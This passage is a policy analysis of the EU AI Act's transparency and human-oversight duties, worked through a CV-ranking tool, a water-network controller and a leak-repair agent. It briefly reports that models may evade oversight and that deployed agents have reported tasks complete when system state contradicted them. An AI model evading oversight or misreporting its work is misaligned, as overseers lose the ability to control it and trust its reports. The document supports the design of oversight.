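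*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar sequence with one more step. Participants see the prediction first and the explanation later, so the researchers can measure what each adds. They conclude that the best form of support depends on the task, and that evaluations should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. A product team can copy this method with few resources. If recruiters change their minds when they see the score but never when they see the reasons, the reasons have little effect on their decisions, however much recruiters say they like them.

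The evidence on uncertainty displays is more limited. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. Signals of the AI's certainty, relevant explanations and feedback on the system's performance were among the factors that influenced this. Three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. The review does not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. Neither does the comparison in Haag's meta-analysis, because some of the AI-only groups had seen confidence scores.

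Showing signs of doubt does not always make people more careful. In the radiology experiment, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it appeared first in a ranked list, with four alternatives, than when it appeared alone. Perhaps a list that resembles a doctor's own differential diagnosis gives the impression that someone has already weighed the alternatives. A designer who wants to communicate uncertainty should probably say directly how often the first answer is wrong.

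### One applicant on three screens

Suppose the CV-ranking tool has placed an applicant 34th out of 200, and the recruiter plans to invite the first 30.

| Version | What the recruiter sees | Contribution to Article 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare score | "Match score 71. Rank 34 of 200." | Very little; the manual and training must supply the rest |
| Explanation | "Match score 71. Rank 34 of 200. Raised by: payroll experience. Lowered by: 14-month career gap; no degree found." | Helps her interpret this score, but gives no indication of how reliable it is |
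| Uncertainty and known limits | "Match score 71, likely range 62–80. The tool cannot reliably separate ranks 20 to 60. It often misreads two-column CVs like this one. Read the original." | Supplies accuracy and a known weak case when she needs them, but no reasons for the score |

The bare score is not automatically unlawful. If an employer trains recruiters well and has them read all 200 CVs, the score matters little. But if a recruiter works down the list, the exact ranks make the tool seem more precise than it is. She has no reason to think that number 34 could just as well have been number 25, so the provider would struggle to argue that she can interpret the output.

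The explanation gives her two things to check. She may open the CV and find the degree in the second column. She may also notice that the tool penalises career gaps, which could disadvantage people who took parental leave. The version with uncertainty would not have revealed this penalty. But "no degree found" sounds like a fact about the applicant when it only describes what the software managed to read, and a busy recruiter may accept it as a reason to move on.

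The third version comes closest to what the instructions must contain, which includes accuracy and the known conditions that affect it. It also tells the recruiter what to do. Its weakness is the "likely range". There is no true match score to measure the error against, so the provider must decide what the range means. It might show how much the score changes when the same CV is reworded, or how far experienced recruiters disagree with the score. The interface should state which of these it shows.

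A sensible design would show the third version by default and let the recruiter open the reasons after she has looked at the CV, but this is a guess until someone tests it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions that such a test could answer. It asks providers how they checked their idea of appropriate transparency with deployers, how they verify that deployers interpret the output correctly, and whether they provide tools for interpreting both the match score and the relative ranking. Recruiters can easily confuse these two, since a candidate who scores 71 may be a good match but rank low in a very strong field. The paper also asks whether the information shown accurately reflects how the algorithm produced the output. It probably doesn't if a language model writes plausible reasons for a score that another model calculated.

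The provider could give three groups of recruiters the same 200 applications, including some from strong applicants whom the tool has ranked too low. It would then count how many of these low rankings each group corrects with each version, and how many correct rankings each group makes worse. These counts would be much better evidence of "sufficient" transparency than a survey asking recruiters whether they found the explanations helpful.

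### The draft standard on transparency

The planned standard for this duty is prEN 18229-2. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. It is not sector-specific and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is unclear from this description whether the draft requires explanations or anything else to appear on screen.

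The numbering has changed several times, which makes older guidance confusing, including the Spanish agency's reference to a single draft, prEN 18229-1. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), an entry from the Serbian standards body, still listed transparency and oversight together as Part 3, but they are now separate parts. An older project page from DIN, the German standards body, shows that 18229-2 was once the number of a draft on accuracy and robustness.

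Part 2 seems to be behind the other two parts. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 28 May 2026 as the date Part 1, on logging, entered public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment on a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the enquiry on Part 3, on human oversight. No enquiry on Part 2 appears to have opened by early December.

The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on applying the high-risk requirements in practice, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these could help before the standard does. Part 2 is meant for every sector, so it probably won't specify whether a hiring tool needs to explain its scores. Schnurr recommends separate guidelines or standards for individual fields to answer that question.

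## What must the interface let a human overseer do?

Article 13 is about whether people can understand a high-risk system's output. Article 14 also requires that they be able to supervise the system "effectively" and step in, particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

Article 14(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, lists what the overseer must be able to do. It mentions a "stop" button but specifies no other controls and no displays or response times, so designers have to work these out for each system.

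### A water network at night

Suppose an AI system regulates the pressure in a city's water network. Every minute it reads the sensors, forecasts demand and sets the pumps and valves in eight zones. Too much pressure bursts pipes, while too little leaves upper floors and fire hydrants without water and can let dirty groundwater in through leaks. The system is high-risk because it protects the network's physical integrity and the utility is a designated critical operator. A software firm is the provider, the utility is the deployer, and the overseer is the person on duty in the control room.

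The system regulates each zone by its lowest reading, so that no street runs short. One night a sensor in zone 5 starts to read 2 bar too low. The system speeds up the pumps until that sensor shows the usual 4 bar. The true pressure is now 6 bar, close to what the zone's old pipes can withstand.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Under Article 14(4)(a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and "duly monitor" its operation, including to detect and address anomalies. A map that colours each zone by the reading the AI system uses would not let her do this, because Zone 5 would turn from red to green as the danger grew.

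The display therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the faulty sensor. For each zone, it could show all pressure readings, the water flow, and what the AI system has just changed. In zone 5, the overseer would see the pumps speeding up, the other pressure readings well above normal, and the flow almost unchanged. If a pipe had burst instead, the flow would have jumped and the other readings would have fallen. The display should also state the relevant limitation where she needs it, for example that the system cannot recognise a drifting sensor by itself.

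She cannot watch eight zones all night with equal attention, so the alarms have to reflect how much time she has.

| Alarm | Example | Time before harm | What the interface does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Demand forecasts have been too low for three days | Days | Adds an entry to the morning review |
| Warning | One sensor in zone 5 disagrees with the rest | Minutes | Sounds an alarm, shows the readings and offers to exclude the sensor |
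| Emergency | A pressure surge reaches the pipes' limit | Seconds | Reports what the relief valves and fixed pump limits have already done |

In an emergency, the protection has to work without relying on the human overseer or the AI system. *Recital 73* supports this by calling, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override.

### Staying alert and interpreting the output

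Article 14(4)(b) requires that the overseer can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Read literally, this is a modest duty. A permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes might satisfy the wording without changing how overseers act.

In its oversight guide, AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency, more usefully recommends that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer then studies how people respond, both before release and during training. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. The water utility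 could replay the night of the drifting sensor in a simulator and measure how long each overseer takes to react. People who expect a test are probably more alert than people on an ordinary night shift, so the results would somewhat overstate how quickly overseers react in practice.

Article 14(4)(c) requires that the overseer be able to correctly interpret the system's output. Here the output is an action, such as running the pumps in zone 5 at 85% of full speed. To judge the action, she needs to know the reason for it and its expected effect. AESIA recommends moving from general to specific information, adapting the language to each kind of user, and using counterfactuals, which describe what the system would have done under different conditions. In zone 5, a single counterfactual would direct her to the fault: "Without sensor 5-12, the pumps would run at 60%."

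### Overriding the system and taking over

Article 14(4)(d) requires that the overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. When a system only gives advice, a person can disregard it by doing nothing. The water system acts by itself every minute, so the overseer needs a control for each of these options:

- Not using it: she can switch zone 5 to manual while the AI system runs the other seven zones.
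- Disregarding: she can reject a planned change before the system carries it out.
- Overriding: she can set the pumps to 60%, and the system has to keep that setting until she releases it. If it recalculates and changes the speed back a minute later, she has not really overridden it.
- Reversing: she can restore the settings from before the fault. This brings back the settings but not the water lost through a burst pipe.

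When she takes over, the manual controls should start from the pumps' current settings. If they start at a default value, the pumps will jump to that value and may cause the surge she wanted to avoid. She also needs to see the trend, the changes the AI system was about to make, and how long she has before pressure reaches the limit. If the AI system gives up control, for instance because it has lost too many sensors, it should warn her while she still has time to prepare.

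Before the overseer confirms that she is handing control back, the screen should show what the AI system will do first. At the end of the shift, it should show the next overseer that zone 5 is on manual and why, since he may otherwise assume that the AI system is controlling it.

### When stopping is dangerous

Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The obvious design is a red button that cuts power to the pumps.

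In a water network, that button could do more damage than the faulty sensor. When pumps stop abruptly, the water already moving through long pipes keeps going and the pressure behind it drops sharply. The resulting pressure wave, called water hammer, can draw in groundwater through leaks and burst pipes when it comes back. Upper floors and hydrants then lose supply, so a problem that began in one zone would spread to the whole city.

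Article 14 does not demand this. What has to come to a halt is the AI system, and the pumps can keep running without it if something else controls them. The designer's task is to decide what that will be:

- Freezing the current settings is simple, but in zone 5 the current settings are the hazard. Even good night-time settings will be wrong when the city gets up and demand rises.
- Returning to the last settings known to be good would lower the pressure in zone 5, but the morning causes the same difficulty.
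- Passing control to a conventional controller with fixed pressure targets is probably the best general solution, provided it does not rely on the same faulty sensor.
- Slowing the pumps to a standstill over several minutes makes sense when a main has broken or the water is contaminated, if storage tanks can supply the hospitals and hydrants meanwhile.

No single safe state suits every emergency, so one button marked "Stop" is too vague. Two controls labelled with their effects would be better, such as "Stop AI, keep water flowing" and "Shut down zone 5 pumps (takes 4 minutes)". The provider should test both on a model of the water network, including with several sensors missing.

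AESIA recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan to restore the process the system supports. This works for the water network if the mechanism immediately deactivates only the AI system and the conventional controller takes over at once, but immediately stopping the pumps would be a mistake.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

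Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to implement. The pressure alarms and manual controls are built in, while the deployer staffs the control room and keeps an engineer on call. Article 14(3) permits "either one or both" types of measure, but a provider could hardly leave everything to the deployer, because Article 14(1) requires the system's design to include suitable interface tools.

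The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same wording in the consolidated text. For the utility, competence means knowing enough about water networks to tell a leak from a faulty sensor. AESIA recommends training overseers on the interface itself and then assessing them, with particular attention whenever a new version arrives.

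An overseer's authority depends partly on the software. If switching zone 5 to manual requires a manager's password, the overseer on the night shift lacks the authority that Article 26(2) requires, even if it is in her job description. The software could also provide some of the support that the Article requires, for example by phoning the engineer on call if she does not acknowledge a warning within a minute.

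The Act seems to require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers have to specify, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to AI agents, argues that deployers do not have to. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) protects deployers' freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which makes little sense if implementing them is optional. AESIA also considers implementation the deployer's job.

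The analysis points to a practical weakness, because the provider has little control over the utility after the sale. If the instructions call for two people at night and the utility employs one, the provider may never find out. A careful provider would therefore build what oversight measures it can into the system, for example by requiring an assigned overseer to log in before automatic control starts.

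AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer and asks the provider only to supply the mechanisms for each level. But the provider must still identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale. If the provider offers the utility a switch between "ask first" and "act alone", it must first assess the risks of both settings.

### How effective, how fast, and how many at once?

Article 14 does not define "effectively". It requires that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do certain things, so a provider does not breach it merely because an overseer misses an alarm. But if almost everyone misses the same alarm in testing, the provider can hardly claim that its design enables overseers to respond.

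Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that compliance checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments with real overseers in many settings take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the water system has a manual mode, but not that a tired overseer will find it in time. A reasonable compromise would be to use a checklist for the functions and a few timed scenarios for the most harmful hazards.

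The Act does not specify how quickly an intervention must work either, but it has to work before the situation becomes dangerous. Suppose pressure in zone 5 would reach a dangerous level 8 minutes after the sensor fails. The software takes 2 minutes to detect the disagreement between sensors, and the pumps need 2 minutes to slow down safely. That leaves the overseer 4 minutes to notice the warning, understand it and decide. If overseers in the simulator typically need 6 minutes, a louder alarm is unlikely to be enough. The provider could detect the fault earlier, add an automatic limit, or restrict how quickly the AI system may raise the pump speed, which is often the easiest way to give the overseer more time.

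Opinions differ on whether a person must approve each decision beforehand. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, where a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It calls human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them, "not particularly recommended" because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo.

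This is sensible for AESIA's examples, an insulin dose and a family's application for aid, but it cannot work for the water system, which would need 11,520 approvals a day if it made one decision a minute in each of eight zones.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) offer a better rule in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They argue that the required form of oversight depends on the provider's risk assessment. Reviewing an action afterwards is not enough on its own if the action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the Act does not require approval in advance.

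The wording of Article 14 supports them. Paragraph 4 mentions reversing an output, which implies that some outputs will already have taken effect. Paragraph 5 requires verification before action for one type of system, which would be odd if the rest of the article required it for all. The utility could therefore let the AI system adjust pumps under continuous monitoring but require approval before it cuts off a whole district.

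The Act also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. The utility should plan for the worst plausible hour, not the average one. A single overseer seems more than enough for ten cities' networks that each produce one serious warning a week, but a storm that cuts the power could cause four networks to raise warnings together, each leaving her 4 minutes to respond. The alarm list should put the warning with the least time left at the top, not the newest one.

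### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although Nannini and colleagues call the obligation absolute.

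According to *Recital 73*, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary delay, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

The interface largely determines whether the second check is independent of the first. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, in a country where this is lawful. If the second reviewer sees "Confirmed by A. Weber" above the two photographs, she has a strong reason to agree. A better design shows her only the photographs until she has given her own answer, and keeps the match from security staff until both reviewers have confirmed it.

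The stadium may not act on a match without two confirmations, but the Act does not specify what happens when reviewers disagree. A design that keeps passing the match to more colleagues until two confirm it would satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

### Agents that act faster than a person can follow

Suppose the software firm adds an AI agent to the water system to deal with leaks. When a pipe breaks, the agent works out which valves to close, closes them, sends a repair crew, orders parts and texts the affected households, taking forty steps in ninety seconds.

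*Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14(4) for naively assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible. This is a fair objection to supervising every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that people cannot approve each action in long chains. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Article 14 allows this approach because it requires measures to be proportionate and suited to the context.

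| Design | In the leak example | Does it plausibly meet Article 14? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent at the start | The overseer switches the agent on for the night | No |
| Approval of every step | She confirms forty steps | On paper, but hardly in practice |
| Approval before chosen steps | She confirms closing a main that supplies a hospital | Yes for those steps, if she has time to judge them |
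| Limits on permissions | The agent can never close two mains at once | As part of a design, not alone |
| Undo | She reopens a valve | For reversible steps |
| Summary for later review | She reads about the night's steps in the morning | Only for low-risk, reversible steps |
| Stop during the task | She withdraws the agent's access to the valves | Required, if it leaves the network in a safe state |

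The most defensible design sets fixed limits on the system, requires the overseer's approval before steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and lets the overseer stop a task partway through. For other steps, undo and summaries can be enough.

**Approval.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start is not enough for oversight, because the person must be able to withdraw permission while the agent is working. It also criticises prompts that only ask "allow this action?", since they do not show people what power they are giving the agent. For the leak agent, a better prompt would read: "Close main 7? This cuts off St Anna Hospital and 2,100 homes for about three hours. Without an answer in two minutes, the agent will close only the smaller valve 7b." The designer has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers, and should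 choose the safer option.

Too many requests can make people approve mechanically, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests lower the quality of review. With too few, the overseer may learn of a step only after it has become irreversible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number as an unsolved research question. Reviewing patterns as well as single steps may help. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes that the software coordinating an agent's work request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. For example, closing a third main within an hour could trigger a review even if each closure was within the rules.

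The agent can keep working while it waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval, and checking those steps against current data before they go ahead. The repair crew can set out while the overseer is still deciding about the main.

The request should also go to someone the utility has assigned and trained to oversee the agent under Article 26(2). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the distinction between user and overseer. If the leak agent sends its question to the planner who started the task, the decision may fall to someone without that assignment or training.

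**Limits.** Nannini and colleagues warn that a model's training may lead it to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this, so the constraints have to lie outside the model. In the water network, the rule "never close two mains at once" belongs in the valve controllers, not just in the agent's instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) maps oversight set up in advance onto the abilities in Article 14(4) and finds the two compatible, but treats it as one layer among several. Whoever set the limits last spring could not foresee tonight's broken pipe, and Article 14(1) requires oversight during use.

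**Undo.** An overseer can usually reopen a valve, but she can't recall a text message sent to 2,100 homes, and a correction may add to the confusion. A short delay before such an action can give her time to stop it. If the agent holds the message for two minutes and shows it to her, she can cancel it before anyone reads it.

**Summaries.** An agent's report is weak evidence of what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Shapira and others in which deployed agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted the report. The morning summary should therefore draw on valve positions and event logs, and highlight any differences from the agent's report.

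**Stopping.** Stopping the agent must also leave the system in a safe state. If the overseer stops the agent after it has closed a main but before it has opened the bypass, a district is left without water. The stop function should treat such steps as a pair and either complete or reverse both. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone foresaw those events, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. Both limitations are reasons to keep the leak agent's range of actions narrow.

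The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. For a high-risk system, the provider should plan this before sale and include it in the original conformity assessment. It should also relax approvals separately for each type of action, because handling a hundred small leaks well is little evidence of how the agent will handle a broken main.

### The draft standard on oversight

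The planned harmonised standard for these duties is prEN 18229-3. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the German public enquiry has since closed. It is still a draft, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which covers several points that Article 14 leaves open. The part on risk management has headings for the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". It is followed by three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. The draft therefore seems to accept that retrospective review can count as oversight, which agrees with Nannini and colleagues but is in some tension with AESIA's preference for having a human approve every action.

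Other headings closely match interface functions. The draft has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. It covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, so it may go further than the wording of Article 14(4)(b). For remote biometric identification, it addresses how to block unreviewed matches and keep the reviewers independent. It also has sections on the measures left to deployers. One of these, on "limitations on residual risk", may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for the deployer to manage.

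The headings contain no numbers, and a standard that covers every sector is unlikely to specify how many minutes the overseer in the control room should have. The provider of the water system will probably still have to work out that figure from the network's hazards. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, covers the same subject, and its German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft may be useful for design work, but following it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

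## Do overseers catch the system's errors?

Article 14 relies on a competent person with suitable information and controls to notice when a high-risk system goes wrong and correct it. Experiments and usage data show that people often fail to do this. They accept wrong output, lose concentration and sometimes reject correct output. Whether oversight reduces harm depends on how often each of these happens, how common the system's errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

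### Why people miss errors and reject good output

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when the overseer of the water network ignores odd pressure readings. In an error of commission, a person follows the system although other evidence contradicts it, as when the recruiter rejects an applicant because the CV-ranking tool found no degree, even though the CV in front of her lists one.

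A more reliable system can make its overseers worse at catching errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a system nearly always works, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the result can be what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

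Loss of vigilance is a related problem. Even an overseer who does not trust the system at all may miss a fault because her mind has wandered after many uneventful hours. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. Telling her to concentrate is unlikely to help for long.

People can also trust a system too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes algorithm aversion as the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm has been shown to be more accurate. An overseer with this tendency can replace good output with something worse. Sterz and colleagues add that some people deliberately override a system because a badly designed job leaves them wanting to feel needed.

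### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested oversight in hiring and lending, where the Act lists high-risk uses. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a small loan to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict an applicant's performance. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. Some decided alone, while others saw the grades and reasons given by a fair or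 a generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually done.

The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI support earned no more than those without it. The researchers conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

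Although the discriminatory AI had only a weak influence on each choice, it changed who got chosen overall. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, professionals no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The overseers followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is evidence against any design that depends on a warning.

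The 55% figure is probably weak evidence about real recruiters, who don't hire people for how fast they can add and who see more than six characteristics. Participants in the follow-up interviews and workshops criticised the choice of characteristics. They also gave three reasons for their behaviour that seem likely to apply in real offices: they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, they never learned whether a decision had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A designer can address the last two, for example by showing recruiters how the applicants they chose later performed. This feedback would be one-sided, because there is no such record for rejected applicants.

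The Commission's own summary, by the EU Policy Lab (2025), is that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Medicine and policing

Doctors in experiments have tended to make the opposite error. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The dermatologists in the experiment on answering first also did worse after wrong advice.

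Confidence in their own judgment may explain why radiologists relied on an AI too much and recruiters too little. The EDPS observes that people defer to a system when the data are so specialised that they feel unqualified to challenge it. The professionals in the hiring and lending study, by contrast, thought they could judge an individual case and a person's "soft" qualities better than the AI could. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. Whatever the cause, a provider can't assume that its overseers will err in a particular direction, and measures against one kind of failure can make the other worse.

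Outside experiments, it is hard to tell justified reliance from automation bias. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Following it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the ratings may have been right. The EDPS advises presuming that a system is making the decisions wherever people rely on it heavily, and designing the oversight accordingly.

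### Approving what an agent does

Some recent evidence on vigilance comes from programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so we would expect a high approval rate. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to exercise judgement when they see the agent's whole plan, and much less when they face dozens or hundreds of separate commands a day.

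Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

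These figures call for caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, its own product. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, more than half would still get through.

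By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk class, but the leak-repair agent in the water network would ask for the same kind of approval. Its overseer could also tire and look for a way to stop the requests. If a provider requires too many approvals, the overseer may stop reviewing individual actions.

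### Oversight as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Here the "signal" is a wrong or unfair output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily she rejects an output when she is unsure. A simple accuracy figure mixes the two.

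Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong outputs (50) | Good outputs (950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer rejects | 30 caught | 95 wrongly rejected |
| Overseer accepts | 20 missed | 855 rightly accepted |

The overseer removes more than half of the errors, but her work looks poor because only 30 of her 125 interventions (24%) are right. The percentage is low mainly because there are 19 times as many good outputs as wrong ones, so rejecting even a small share of the good ones leads to many mistaken interventions.

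Whether the overseer does more good than harm depends on what follows a rejection. If a colleague takes a careful second look, the 95 mistaken rejections only waste time. If her own decision replaces the output and is wrong in those 95 cases, total errors rise from 50 to 115. Oversight is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 3.2 times as much damage as a mistaken rejection (95 mistaken rejections divided by 30 caught errors). That could easily be true in the water network, since a burst main is much worse than an unnecessary check. For a CV-ranking tool, the two mistakes may do about the same damage.

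The balance gets worse as errors become rarer. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs she catches and *f* the share of good outputs she rejects, then the share of her interventions that are right is *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*). With *h* at 60% and *f* at 10%, the results for 1,000 outputs are:

| Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | Good outputs rejected | Interventions that are right |
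| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 60% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.6% |

A provider that reduces its model's errors from 50 to 10 has made the system safer, but the same overseer now rejects more than 16 good outputs for each error she catches. In practice, after many needless interventions, she would probably become more reluctant to intervene and catch fewer of the remaining errors.

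The next table shows the effect of such a change. It uses the standard version of the theory, keeps her sensitivity constant, and changes only how readily she rejects.

| Attitude | Errors caught (of 50) | Good outputs rejected (of 950) | Interventions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| As before | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Suspicious | 42 | 285 | 13% |

None of these attitudes is best in general, and moving between them doesn't make the overseer better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A banner saying that the AI can make mistakes may well only make her more suspicious. If she can compare the faulty pressure sensor with the others in its zone, she has a new way to recognise the error. This improves her sensitivity, so she can catch more errors without rejecting more good outputs.

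Another option is to filter what she reviews. Suppose a filter selects 200 of the 1,000 outputs, including 40 of the 50 errors. At her usual rates she catches 24 errors and rejects 16 good outputs, so 60% of her interventions are right. But she catches six fewer errors than before, and she never sees the ten that the filter missed. The filter reduces the number of missed errors only if she uses the time it saves to review more closely. If she then catches 80% of the errors in the selected outputs, the total rises to 32.

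All of these calculations require someone to know which outputs are wrong. When the error is unfairness, there may be nobody who knows, and a single output may not reveal it. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and others, the provider of a hiring tool treats it as a sign of unfairness if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool selects three women and four men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU equality law does not bind her to the provider's formula. A recruiter who sees applicants one at a time wouldn't notice the difference in rates.

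*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. For the CV-ranking tool, this could mean giving an equality officer a monthly view of selection rates, in addition to the recruiter's screen.

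### Four conditions for effective oversight

Signal detection describes how well an overseer performs, but not what she needs to perform well. Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The design choices in this table apply those conditions to the water network and the CV-ranking tool.

| Condition | What it means | A design choice that helps | What can undermine it |
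| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Manual pump control that works before pressure reaches the limit | An override that is available for only a few seconds |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what would reduce the risk | Readings from every sensor, including those the AI system ignores | A score that she sees before she has looked at the case |
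| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Active tasks during quiet hours, and alarms that regain her attention | Exhaustion and monotony |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A reviewer who has no hiring target to meet | Extra paperwork for each override |

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk, even if her employer has named her as the person in charge. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversaw a drone, suggests that overseers sense this. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than those who had one. These are feelings, not measures of performance, but an overseer who thinks that nothing she does matters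 has little reason to stay alert.

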